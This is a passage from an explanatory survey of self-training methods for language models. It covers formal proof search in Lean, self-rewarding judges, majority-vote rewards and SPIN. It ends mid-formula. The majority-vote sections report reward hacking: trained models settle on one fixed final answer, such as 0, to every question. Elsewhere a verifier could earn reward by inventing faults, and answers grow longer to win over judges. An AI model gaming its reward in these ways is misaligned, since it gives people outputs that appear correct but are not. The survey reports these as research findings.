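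A search also needs a reliable test of success. Formal proofs, like games, can be checked exactly. People write theorems and their proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small piece of its code, the kernel, checks every logical step. Most proofs consist of tactics, commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones. To prove that $n \le m$ implies $n + k \le m + k$, for example, a tactic for induction on $k$ leaves two goals, the case $k = 0$ and the step from $k$ to $k + 1$. Each goal needs only one working tactic, but the proof is complete only when every goal left by that tactic is also proved.

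If a theorem needs 20 tactics in a row and the model picks a suitable one half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries ($0.5^{20}$), so filtering whole attempts would yield almost no training data. A search that could check after each tactic whether it had helped would need about two tries per step, or 40 in all. Real searches fall somewhere in between. Lean can immediately check whether a tactic is valid but not whether it leads towards a proof, so a network has to estimate the latter.

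According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the first work of this kind in Lean ran expert iteration through an interface called lean-gym. HyperTree Proof Search then adapted Monte Carlo tree search to proofs that split into several goals.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024, and Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's algorithm, which it applies to proofs in Lean instead of board games. People had written very little mathematics in formal languages, so Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems in ordinary language into Lean statements (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). The model turned about 1 million problems into about 80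 million statements, according to Chen and Jiang's *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

The translations did not all have to be right, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. For example, $n - 1$ is always less than $n$ in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. Since $0 - 1 = 0$ in Lean, a careless translation of the claim is false when $n = 0$, but it still makes a usable exercise with an exact answer.

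During training, the system prioritized statements that it had not yet solved or solved only some of the time, and it searched more on those it had repeatedly failed to solve. Each proof or disproof that Lean accepted became training data, and the improved network could then solve harder statements. Chen and Jiang add that the system also needed fewer search steps on problems it could already solve, as one would expect if the network was absorbing the results of the search.

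Some problems are still too hard for the trained network to solve even once. AlphaProof handles these with test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes many variants of the hard problem, such as special cases, generalisations and versions with slightly different assumptions. The system then repeats the training loop on the variants and the original. Learning from proofs of the easier variants changes the network's weights, which can let it prove the original. This takes a lot of compute, because the system trains on a whole new set of problems to get a single proof.

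The method's best-known test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and a number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold, and AlphaProof earned 21 of those points.

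The systems were not held to contest conditions. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the slowest solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Before the contest, the systems trained for weeks on millions of problems. Chen and Jiang estimate that training took tens of thousands of TPU-days, which few university groups could obtain.

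### Open provers in 2026

Many open provers keep the training cycle but drop the tree search. DeepSeek-Prover, from 2024, translated competition problems into Lean, wrote whole proofs, trained on the ones that Lean accepted and repeated the process. This is STaR's loop with a proof checker in place of stored answers, and the "search" is many attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 follows a similar cycle and can revise a failed proof using Lean's error messages. Some loops, including Self-play Theorem Prover and Self-Guided Self-Play, also have the model invent the statements it tries to prove.

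These provers do well on high-school problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-weight version of Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 90.2% of MiniF2F, a set of such problems, with 8,192 attempts at each. They do much worse on PutnamBench, which has 672 problems from an American university competition. The results below are from a January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026).

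| System | Problems solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, a general model | 28 | 10 calls to tools |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (ByteDance) | 581 | 10 days on an H20 chip |
| Aleph Prover | 668 | $68 on average |

The budgets differ too much for a fair ranking, but the gap between the open provers and the best commercial systems is large. In April, *Compile to Compress* (2026) made better use of Lean's output to raise Goedel-Prover-V2 to 110 of the 672 problems, a small gain but the best result among provers of about 32 billion weights. By 30 September, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several systems reported solving all 672.

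PutnamBench problems date back to 1962, and their solutions are public, so some of this success may be recall. The 2025 competition is a cleaner test. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent is open source, but it is built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with added Lean tools, so its underlying model is not open.

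General language models have taken over much of the work of specially trained provers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points at the IMO, and that the OpenAI model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. In AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) present in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, AlphaProof is a tool that a Gemini-based agent can call. The system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, at a few hundred dollars each. (These are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind.)

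The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a simpler agent, using only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean's error messages, could also prove all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest. This agent uses Lean's feedback to guide its next attempt, but the model's weights don't change, so it is not a self-training loop. The result is fairly strong evidence that a good general model doesn't need a specialised prover on problems like these. It is weaker evidence that the training cycle is unnecessary, since the general model may have trained on proofs that Lean had accepted.

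### The statement also has to be right

Expert iteration depends on scoring the results of a search correctly. If the scorer is a learned model, as in ReST-MCTS*, a wider search is more likely to find attempts that the scorer wrongly rates highly, and training then teaches the language model to imitate them. Checking attempts with the proof assistant Lean avoids this problem, but only for formal proofs.

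The loop also needs a steady supply of formal statements, and these depend on definitions that people have written in Lean. AlphaProof left plane geometry to AlphaGeometry 2 partly because Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, did not cover it well enough. Research that introduces new concepts is harder still, because someone has to formalise the concepts before the search can begin. *Pythagoras-Prover* gets more statements by altering existing ones, but some of its five kinds of alteration produced near-copies that added little. It checked the new statements partly through a review by Claude Opus 4.5, which gives a much weaker guarantee than Lean gives for proofs.

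Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. A problem mistranslated into Lean can often still be used for training, though if its assumptions accidentally contradict each other, the proof is trivial and the model learns little from it. When people want an answer to a particular question, a valid proof of a mistranslated version doesn't answer it.

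This matters for any proof too long to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published about 17 million lines of Lean code as a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann Hypothesis. Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof checkers and used two independent tools to confirm that the code's statement matched Mathlib's standard definition, according to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, announced in September, also passed Lean's checks, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians were debating whether it answered the original question.

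## Rewards the model produces itself

No program can check a letter or a piece of advice the way Lean checks a proof, so for such tasks researchers have used language models to score answers. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, is the best-known early example. People wrote a list of principles, and a model used them to criticise and revise its own answers and to choose between pairs of answers. Researchers trained a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a numerical score, on those choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly.

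The reward model stayed fixed during that last stage, so it could not improve along with the language model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) dropped the separate reward model and had the language model score its own outputs, hoping that training would improve its writing and its judging together.

### One model as writer and judge

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, on two small sets of examples. One held 3,200 prompts and answers written by people. The other held 1,630 examples of judging, each with a prompt, an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. A copy of the model wrote these judgments, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as human raters. After this seed training, each round had four steps.

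1. A fixed model writes new prompts that resemble the human-written ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer, adding a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the loop averages the scores.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt become a preference pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the model on the pairs.

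The paper counts the seed training as the first of its three iterations, so the results below include two rounds of self-training, on about 4,000 and 7,000 pairs.

| | Seed training only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

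The second row shows that the model got slightly better at judging, even though neither round included any judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scoring an answer against a list of criteria is a form of instruction-following, so it improves when instruction-following does. But most of the model's judging ability came from people. Before it saw the human-filtered judging examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Those examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds added 3.0. The judging was also sensitive to the wording of the scoring prompt. A differently worded prompt, also on a five-point scale, cut the agreement of a model without judging examples from 65.1% to 26.6%.

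The gains were mostly in general writing and were smaller in mathematics and reasoning. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 57.5% to 53.1% over the two rounds. The researchers think the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. They also tried training on only the high-scoring answers, much as ReST does, but this didn't help. The model's own scores seem more informative about which of two answers is better than about whether either is good.

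Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings, and tested only one model. They also noted that the model's answers were getting longer and that judges tend to score longer answers higher. Later work confirmed both concerns.

### Why the gains fade

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tried self-rewarding on Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with about 7 billion weights. Models of this size judged so badly when prompted that performance fell in the first round. The researchers therefore used a score that DPO provides without any judging prompt. It measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was under a reference model:

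$$r(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loop ranked five answers to each prompt by this score and paired the top one with the bottom one. The table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests and GSM8K.

| Model | Source of the reward | Seed training only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Itself | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
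| Llama-3 | Itself, with CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3 | Outside model | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Llama-2 | Itself | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama-2 | Itself, with CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama-2 | Outside model | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfident labels. If all five answers are about equally good, which ones rank highest and lowest depends on noise, but DPO trains on the ranking as if it were certain. The model trained on that noise then judges the next round, so errors can build up.

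CREAM, their repair, compares two rankings of the same answers, one by the current model and one by the previous round's model. It averages the agreement between them over all prompts to get a number $C$ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is what unrelated rankings would give. Training then uses each pair $(y^+, y^-)$ in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^-, y^+).$$

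The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. This version's loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for $y^+$ equals $C$. If the rankings agree at 0.73, the model should prefer $y^+$ with 73% confidence, and at 0.5 it should have no preference.

Plain self-rewarding on Llama-3 gave agreement of 0.39 and 0.46 in the two rounds, so successive versions of the model disagreed more often than they agreed. CREAM raised this to 0.73 and 0.92. But a model can agree with its earlier self and still be wrong, and even with CREAM the models picked the better answer of a pair at most about 70% of the time. On Llama-2, an outside reward model helped by the tasks' correct answers added ten points, while CREAM added one. CREAM mostly keeps a weak judge from making the model worse, and it adds little information about which answers are right.

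The two kinds of self-made score can also contradict each other. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B for three rounds and compared its prompted judgments with the score $r(y)$ above. The two disagreed on about half of the pairs in every round. This is unsurprising, because the prompted judge was right only about 50% of the time on a standard test of such judgments, and a judge at chance level disagrees with any other signal half the time.

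In the same paper, three rounds of self-rewarding raised the win rate of a version of Mistral-7B that already followed instructions from 16.1% to 28.4% against GPT-4 Turbo, but its answers also became 85% longer. Corrected for length, the win rate peaked at 26.7% in the first round and ended at 24.0%, up from 23.5% at the start, which suggests that nearly all of the overall gain came from longer answers.

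Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement between the two scores, trained only on pairs where the scores agreed, and corrected the scores for length. The corrected win rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0%. Labels on which both scores agreed were also more accurate than those from either score alone, which suggests that their errors partly differ. Accuracy on GSM8K and on a broad knowledge test hardly changed.

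### Judging one step at a time

Mathematics is particularly hard for a judge that scores whole answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* that GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored complete mathematical solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for a single next step.

In their loop, which builds on this, the model writes six candidates for each step of a solution and compares them in pairs. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the best one. DPO then trains the model on individual steps instead of whole answers.

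The results are good but uneven. Over three rounds, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on MATH rose from 69.5% to 73.3% with step-level judging and from 69.0% to 70.2% with whole-answer judging. A 72-billion-weight model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 55.9% to 60.6% with step-level judging and fell from 57.1% to 55.8% without it. But that average counts each test equally, and about four fifths of the gain with step-level judging came from solving eight more problems in two contests that have 70 problems in total. The model gained about one point each on GSM8K and MATH.

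These models also had outside help at the start. Their seed judgments came from o1, a stronger OpenAI model, and had to agree with those of a reward model trained on human labels of reasoning steps. The smaller model judged steps correctly 92.8% of the time before the rounds and 92.2% after them, and the larger one 95.6% both times. So the models improved at mathematics without improving as judges, by using judging ability that the seed data had already supplied.

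### A verifier that looks for faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, put much more work into the judge. Their task was proofs in ordinary language, which have no final answer to compare and which Lean can't check. They started from the problem that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious errors, and that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tends to declare it correct.

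The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and then score it, with a reward that depended on how close its score was to the mathematicians'. But the verifier could get the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. The mathematicians therefore also rated some of the verifier's reports, and those ratings were used to train a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported faults were real. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier gave those scores too, so they partly measure how well the verifier learned to get high ratings from it.

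The prover must produce a proof and an assessment of that proof. If the verifier gives the proof a score $s$, the prover gives itself $s'$, and the assessment earns a quality rating $m$, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m.$$

The table shows what this pays when the written assessment gets full marks for quality ($m = 1$).

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
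|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A false claim of success always costs something, and a prover that can spot a fault does best by fixing it before it finishes.

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new training data. In the last two iterations, an automatic procedure labelled the proofs in place of the mathematicians. The verifier wrote many reports on each proof, and the meta-verification step checked every fault they mentioned. If this step confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no report found a genuine fault, it got a 1. This works because confirming a fault is easier than finding it. If each report has a 30% chance of catching an error, 16 independent reports all miss it only 0.3% of the time. More reports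 don't help with an error that the verifier never detects. The procedure would label that proof as perfect and train the next verifier on it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in their checks, which covered only a few iterations.

The final model, which both wrote and checked the proofs, solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. The IMO result is the cleaner test, because the Putnam problems had been public for about a year. The search took a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reports on each proof. The model still could not solve the hardest IMO-level problems, but it usually identified the real faults in the proofs it could not complete.

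Compared with the loops that rely on a prompt and a five-point scale, this is strong evidence that a model can learn to judge its own work where no automatic checker exists. Experts first had to score both proofs and reports, so only the later rounds ran entirely on the model's own rewards.

### Confidence as a reward

Some loops have no judge and compute the reward from the probabilities the model assigns as it writes. Intuitor, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, rewards "self-certainty". At each token, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary, and averages this over the answer. The reward is high when the model puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens. This reward helps to the extent that the model is more confident when it is right.

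Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical guarantee for repeated self-rewarding, and it is really a guarantee about confidence. The paper defines the reward for an answer as the model's own log-probability, $r_t(y) = \log p_t(y \mid x)$. Each round looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the current one. With a strength setting $\beta$, the exact solution of that problem is

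$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r_t(y)} = p_t(y \mid x)^{1+\beta}.$$

Each round raises the probabilities to a power and rescales them, which makes likely answers more likely. If a question has a right answer with probability 0.4 and a wrong one with probability 0.6, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the wrong answer's probability reaches about 0.8 after three rounds and then approaches 1.

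The theorem covers the realistic case in which the model learns from $n$ samples per round. Let $y_T^*$ be the model's single likeliest answer after $T$ rounds. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

$$\Pr_x\big[p_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B\,q^{\,T-1}}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2},\quad B = \kappa_0^{1/2},\quad q = \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}.$$

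The left side is the share of prompts on which the model still doesn't assign high probability to its most likely answer. On the right, $\kappa_0$ measures how little probability the starting model gave its most likely answers, $c$ is the lowest probability that any most likely answer has during training, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between the most likely answer and the runner-up. Because $q$ is less than 1, the second term in the numerator shrinks with each round, by a factor of about 3.3 when $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$. The starting model's uncertainty therefore matters less with each round, though the paper also proves that a single round from the same start can fail badly.

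Fu and colleagues say that this explains why self-rewarding works, and that it matches the pattern of quick early gains followed by a plateau. The bound does match that pattern, but it doesn't depend on whether the favourite answer is correct, and the model in the two-answer example satisfies it by becoming certain of the wrong answer. The assumption about the reward also matters, because in the method of Yuan and colleagues the model scores a finished answer against a list of criteria, and that score can differ from the answer's probability. If the two were always the same, the judge would add nothing to what the model already preferred. Given several technical assumptions, including that training can reach the best possible model, the guarantee shows that the loop settles down, but not whether the result is any good.

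### Majority vote

A loop can also set rewards by a vote among the model's own answers to a maths question. The model attempts the question many times, the most common final answer becomes the provisional key, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward of 1. The method relies on the well-established observation that the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. Because voting needs no stored answers, a model can train on the test questions themselves before answering them. Zuo and colleagues proposed this as test-time reinforcement learning in 2025. R-Zero, a loop in which a model also writes the questions, gets its answer keys from the same kind of vote.

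On the question where the model has a 40% chance of the right answer and a 60% chance of the wrong one, the wrong answer will usually win a vote among 32 attempts, and training will then reward the mistake. In the one-logit model used earlier for GRPO, a correct answer key would raise the right answer's logit by 0.49, while the vote lowers it by 0.49. After three such steps, the chance of a right answer would be 74% with the key and 15% with the vote.

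This can still look like progress across a whole set of questions. The table shows a made-up example with 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, where training continues until the model answers each question the same way every time.

| Questions | Right at the start | After training on votes | After training on a correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 where the right answer is more common | 60% | 100% | 100% |
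| 30 where the wrong answer is more common | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| All 100 | 54% | 70% | 100% |

Accuracy rises by 16 points to 70%, but the model no longer solves 30 questions that it used to get right 40% of the time. A majority vote over the starting model's attempts would also have scored about 70%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question goes to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

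Real training differs from the table because the model answers all the questions with the same weights. Good habits learned on the 70 questions might carry over and fix some of the 30, but bad habits can carry over too.

### Gains, then reward hacking

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, measured both effects with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They ran the same algorithm with majority-vote rewards and with rewards based on correct answer keys, using 16 questions and 32 attempts at each question per training step. They trained on three sets of problems and tested on others, averaging accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and another contest, the AMC.

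Training with voting roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three training sets, and on two of them it matched the peak accuracy of training with correct answer keys. On the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, voting kept pace for about 400 to 600 steps and reached about 75% of the final performance of training with correct keys. Accuracy under voting then fell sharply, while training with correct keys kept improving. The same collapse occurred on the MATH problems when training ran for more than two passes through the data.

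As the accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and the model's outputs moved abruptly away from the original model's. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This is the best possible strategy under a majority vote because thirty-two identical answers always agree, and giving one answer to everything is easier than solving the problems.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-weight Qwen model trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards ended up answering 0 regardless of the question. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out in one attempt that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. Every attempt gave the same final answer, and the reward depended only on that answer, so each attempt earned the full reward.

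*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same kind of collapse on three other small Qwen models trained on MATH. Its remedy takes the answer key for each question from a vote among attempts at a rephrased version. This makes it harder for the model to earn reward by agreeing with itself, and the accuracy of the votes stayed stable. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, when accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers peaks. That is sensible, but it brings back the need for known answers, because the model's own reward keeps rising and can't be used to decide when to stop.

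### Random rewards as a control

A rise in accuracy doesn't show that the reward was informative. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and randomly assigned rewards, and accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points. Rewards based on majority vote added 27.1 points, and rewards based on correct answer keys added 29.1. On this model and test, majority vote therefore raised accuracy by only about six points more than random rewards did, and even correct answer keys by only about eight more. Random rewards often produced no gain in Llama and OLMo models.

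This seems to contradict the zero-gradient argument. A random reward is unrelated to the attempt it is attached to, so the pushes should cancel on average. The paper attributes the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Clipping prevents exact cancellation and favours outputs that were already likely. Qwen2.5-Math already had a useful habit of working through problems in the style of a computer program, and training raised the share of its answers that did so from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo had less of this habit for training to strengthen.

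Later work questions whether the test scores measure reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also from 2025, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of MATH test problems, and the model reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time. It almost never did so on problems written after its release, so the MATH test set was probably in its training data. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may need only a small nudge towards its usual style to recall an answer it has seen.

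Both findings affect how to interpret the gains that Shafayat and colleagues reported with the same Qwen model. Of their three tests, the 2025 AIME definitely came after the model's release, but the paper's main comparison averages all three. Some of the early match between training with votes and training with correct keys may therefore be an effect that any reward would have had on this model. The collapse on DAPO is harder to explain this way, because training with correct keys on the same problems didn't collapse.

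According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without answer keys works. The paper proposes that wrong votes on unrelated questions push the weights in different directions and can largely cancel across a batch, so training on many wrong votes may still move the model roughly where a correct key would. Errors that the wrong votes share are dangerous because their pushes add up, as happens when a model answers 0 to everything.

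## Self-play fine-tuning against earlier versions of the model

A loop can do without a judge if it has good example answers to compare with the model's attempts. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loop called SPIN based on this idea. SPIN starts from a model that has already had ordinary fine-tuning on a set of prompts and example answers, known as demonstrations, and reuses that set. Each round has three steps.

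1. The current model writes its own answer to each prompt.
2. The loop pairs that answer with the demonstration for the same prompt and always marks the demonstration as better.
3. Training makes the demonstration more probable relative to the model's answer. The new model then writes the answers for the next round.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a game between two versions of one model. The old version writes answers, and the new version learns to tell them apart from the demonstrations. Generative adversarial networks, an older method, use a separate network as the detector. SPIN instead scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the new version than under the old one, so the same change in the weights makes the new version better at detection and more likely to write the demonstrations.

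### The loss, and where the loop stops

Let $y$ be the demonstration for prompt $x$, $y'$ the model's own answer, $p_t$ the current model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. SPIN minimises the average of

$$\ell\left(\lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}\right), \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive setting. This is the DPO loss with two changes. The reference is last round's model instead of a fixed one, and the worse answer always comes from that model, so nobody has to judge the pair.

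If the model already produces each answer as often as it appears in the demonstrations, so that $p_t = p_{\text{data}}$, the two answers in a pair come from the same distribution. Any change to the weights that produces a gap of $z$ therefore produces a gap of $-z$ equally often. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ is never below $\ell(0)$, the loss of the unchanged model, so no change can lower the loss and the loop stops.

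If the two distributions differ, the exact solution of a round is

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

provided that the network can represent it. This always differs from $p_t$, so the loop cannot stop anywhere else. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, and the better one makes up 80% of the demonstrations but only 40% of the model's answers. With $\lambda = 2$, its probability goes to 62%, 72% and 76% over three rounds and then approaches 80%.

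The demonstrations therefore limit how good the model can become, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They can also make a model worse. If the better answer made up only 30% of the demonstrations, the same formula would move a model that gives it 40% of the time down towards 30%. This can happen because SPIN never checks whether the model's answer is better than the demonstration.

SPIN has the same optimum as ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, so it can only bring a model closer to the target that fine-tuning already gave it. Each round also starts in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning because, by the zero-gradient argument, the model's own answers contribute nothing on average to the first update. The answers begin to matter once the weights have changed, because they then come from an older version of the model, and training pushes the new version away from it.

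### What SPIN achieved

Chen and colleagues started with a version of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, that had been fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues. They ran four rounds of self-play on 50,000 of the prompts from those dialogues. The average below covers six standard tests, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| | Average of six tests | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
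|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 |
| Round 1 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 |
| Round 2 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 55.2 |
| Round 3 | 63.0 | 38.1 | 54.9 |
| Round 4 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 |

Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average from 58.1 to 57.2. DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged reached 61.3, and SPIN exceeded that in its second round. Training longer in the first round did not match the gain from a second round with newly generated answers.

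The gains shrank from 2.7 points to 0.2. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had reached its limit, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds, which contributed to the decline. In the last round they raised what appears to be $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5, which makes each update even smaller. The theory fits the early rounds poorly too. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact solution in the two-answer example would give the better answer a probability of almost 100% after one round and almost 0% after the next. The runs must have stopped far short of the exact solution, probably because training was short and the learning rate was low.

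The dialogues used as demonstrations came from OpenAI's models, although the paper calls them human data. Another language model, probably a stronger one, therefore set the ceiling in this experiment, and SPIN's gains here count as distillation under the stricter definition in the first section.

In one sample answer, the starting model made up exact percentages when asked how people in Southampton commute, while the demonstration answer was a disclaimer about having no access to current data. After one round, the model began with a similar disclaimer and gave no percentages. But when asked about the economy of another English town, the model from the third round gave the disclaimer and then quoted precise growth forecasts from a supposed 2019 report, so it had learned to give disclaimers better than it had learned to avoid unsupported figures.

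SPIN has since become a baseline for newer self-training loops. In a 2026 comparison, Wang and colleagues trained two base models five times with each method and averaged accuracy over seven maths benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| STaR | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| SPIN | 45.3% | 51.4% |
| R-Zero | 48.9% | 54.7% |

SPIN scored about a point higher than STaR and clearly lower than R-Zero, which also generates its own problems. The researchers ran these baselines to show the merits of their own method, so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution. Over 15 rounds on the smaller model, all the baselines rose, levelled off and then declined. The fixed-point result suggests that SPIN should level off without declining, but it assumes exact optimisation and unlimited data, which real runs don't have.

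### Preferences that go round in a circle

Other methods keep the earlier version as an opponent but replace the demonstrations with a judge. They look for a policy, a set of probabilities over possible answers, that no other policy beats when the judge compares their answers.

Most reward models give each answer $y$ one score $r(y)$ and turn scores into preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula,

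$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}},$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. Chess ratings work in much the same way. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, this forces preferences to be transitive, which real ones need not be.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three answers and three equally large groups of raters. The first group prefers A to B, the second prefers B to C, and the third prefers C to A. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs and chooses at random. The pooled preferences form a cycle, although no single group's preferences do. A beats B with probability $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$, and B beats C and C beats A with the same probability.

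No set of scores can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The first two results require $r(A) > r(B) > r(C)$, so A would have to beat C. The best-fitting scores are all equal, which predicts a tie for every pair. The table shows how often each policy wins.

| | Against always A | Against always B | Against always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
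| Always C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Each a third of the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any policy that always gives the same answer loses to another one. The equal mix never loses on average, and it is the Nash equilibrium of the game in which two policies each try to be preferred. In general, the target is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$
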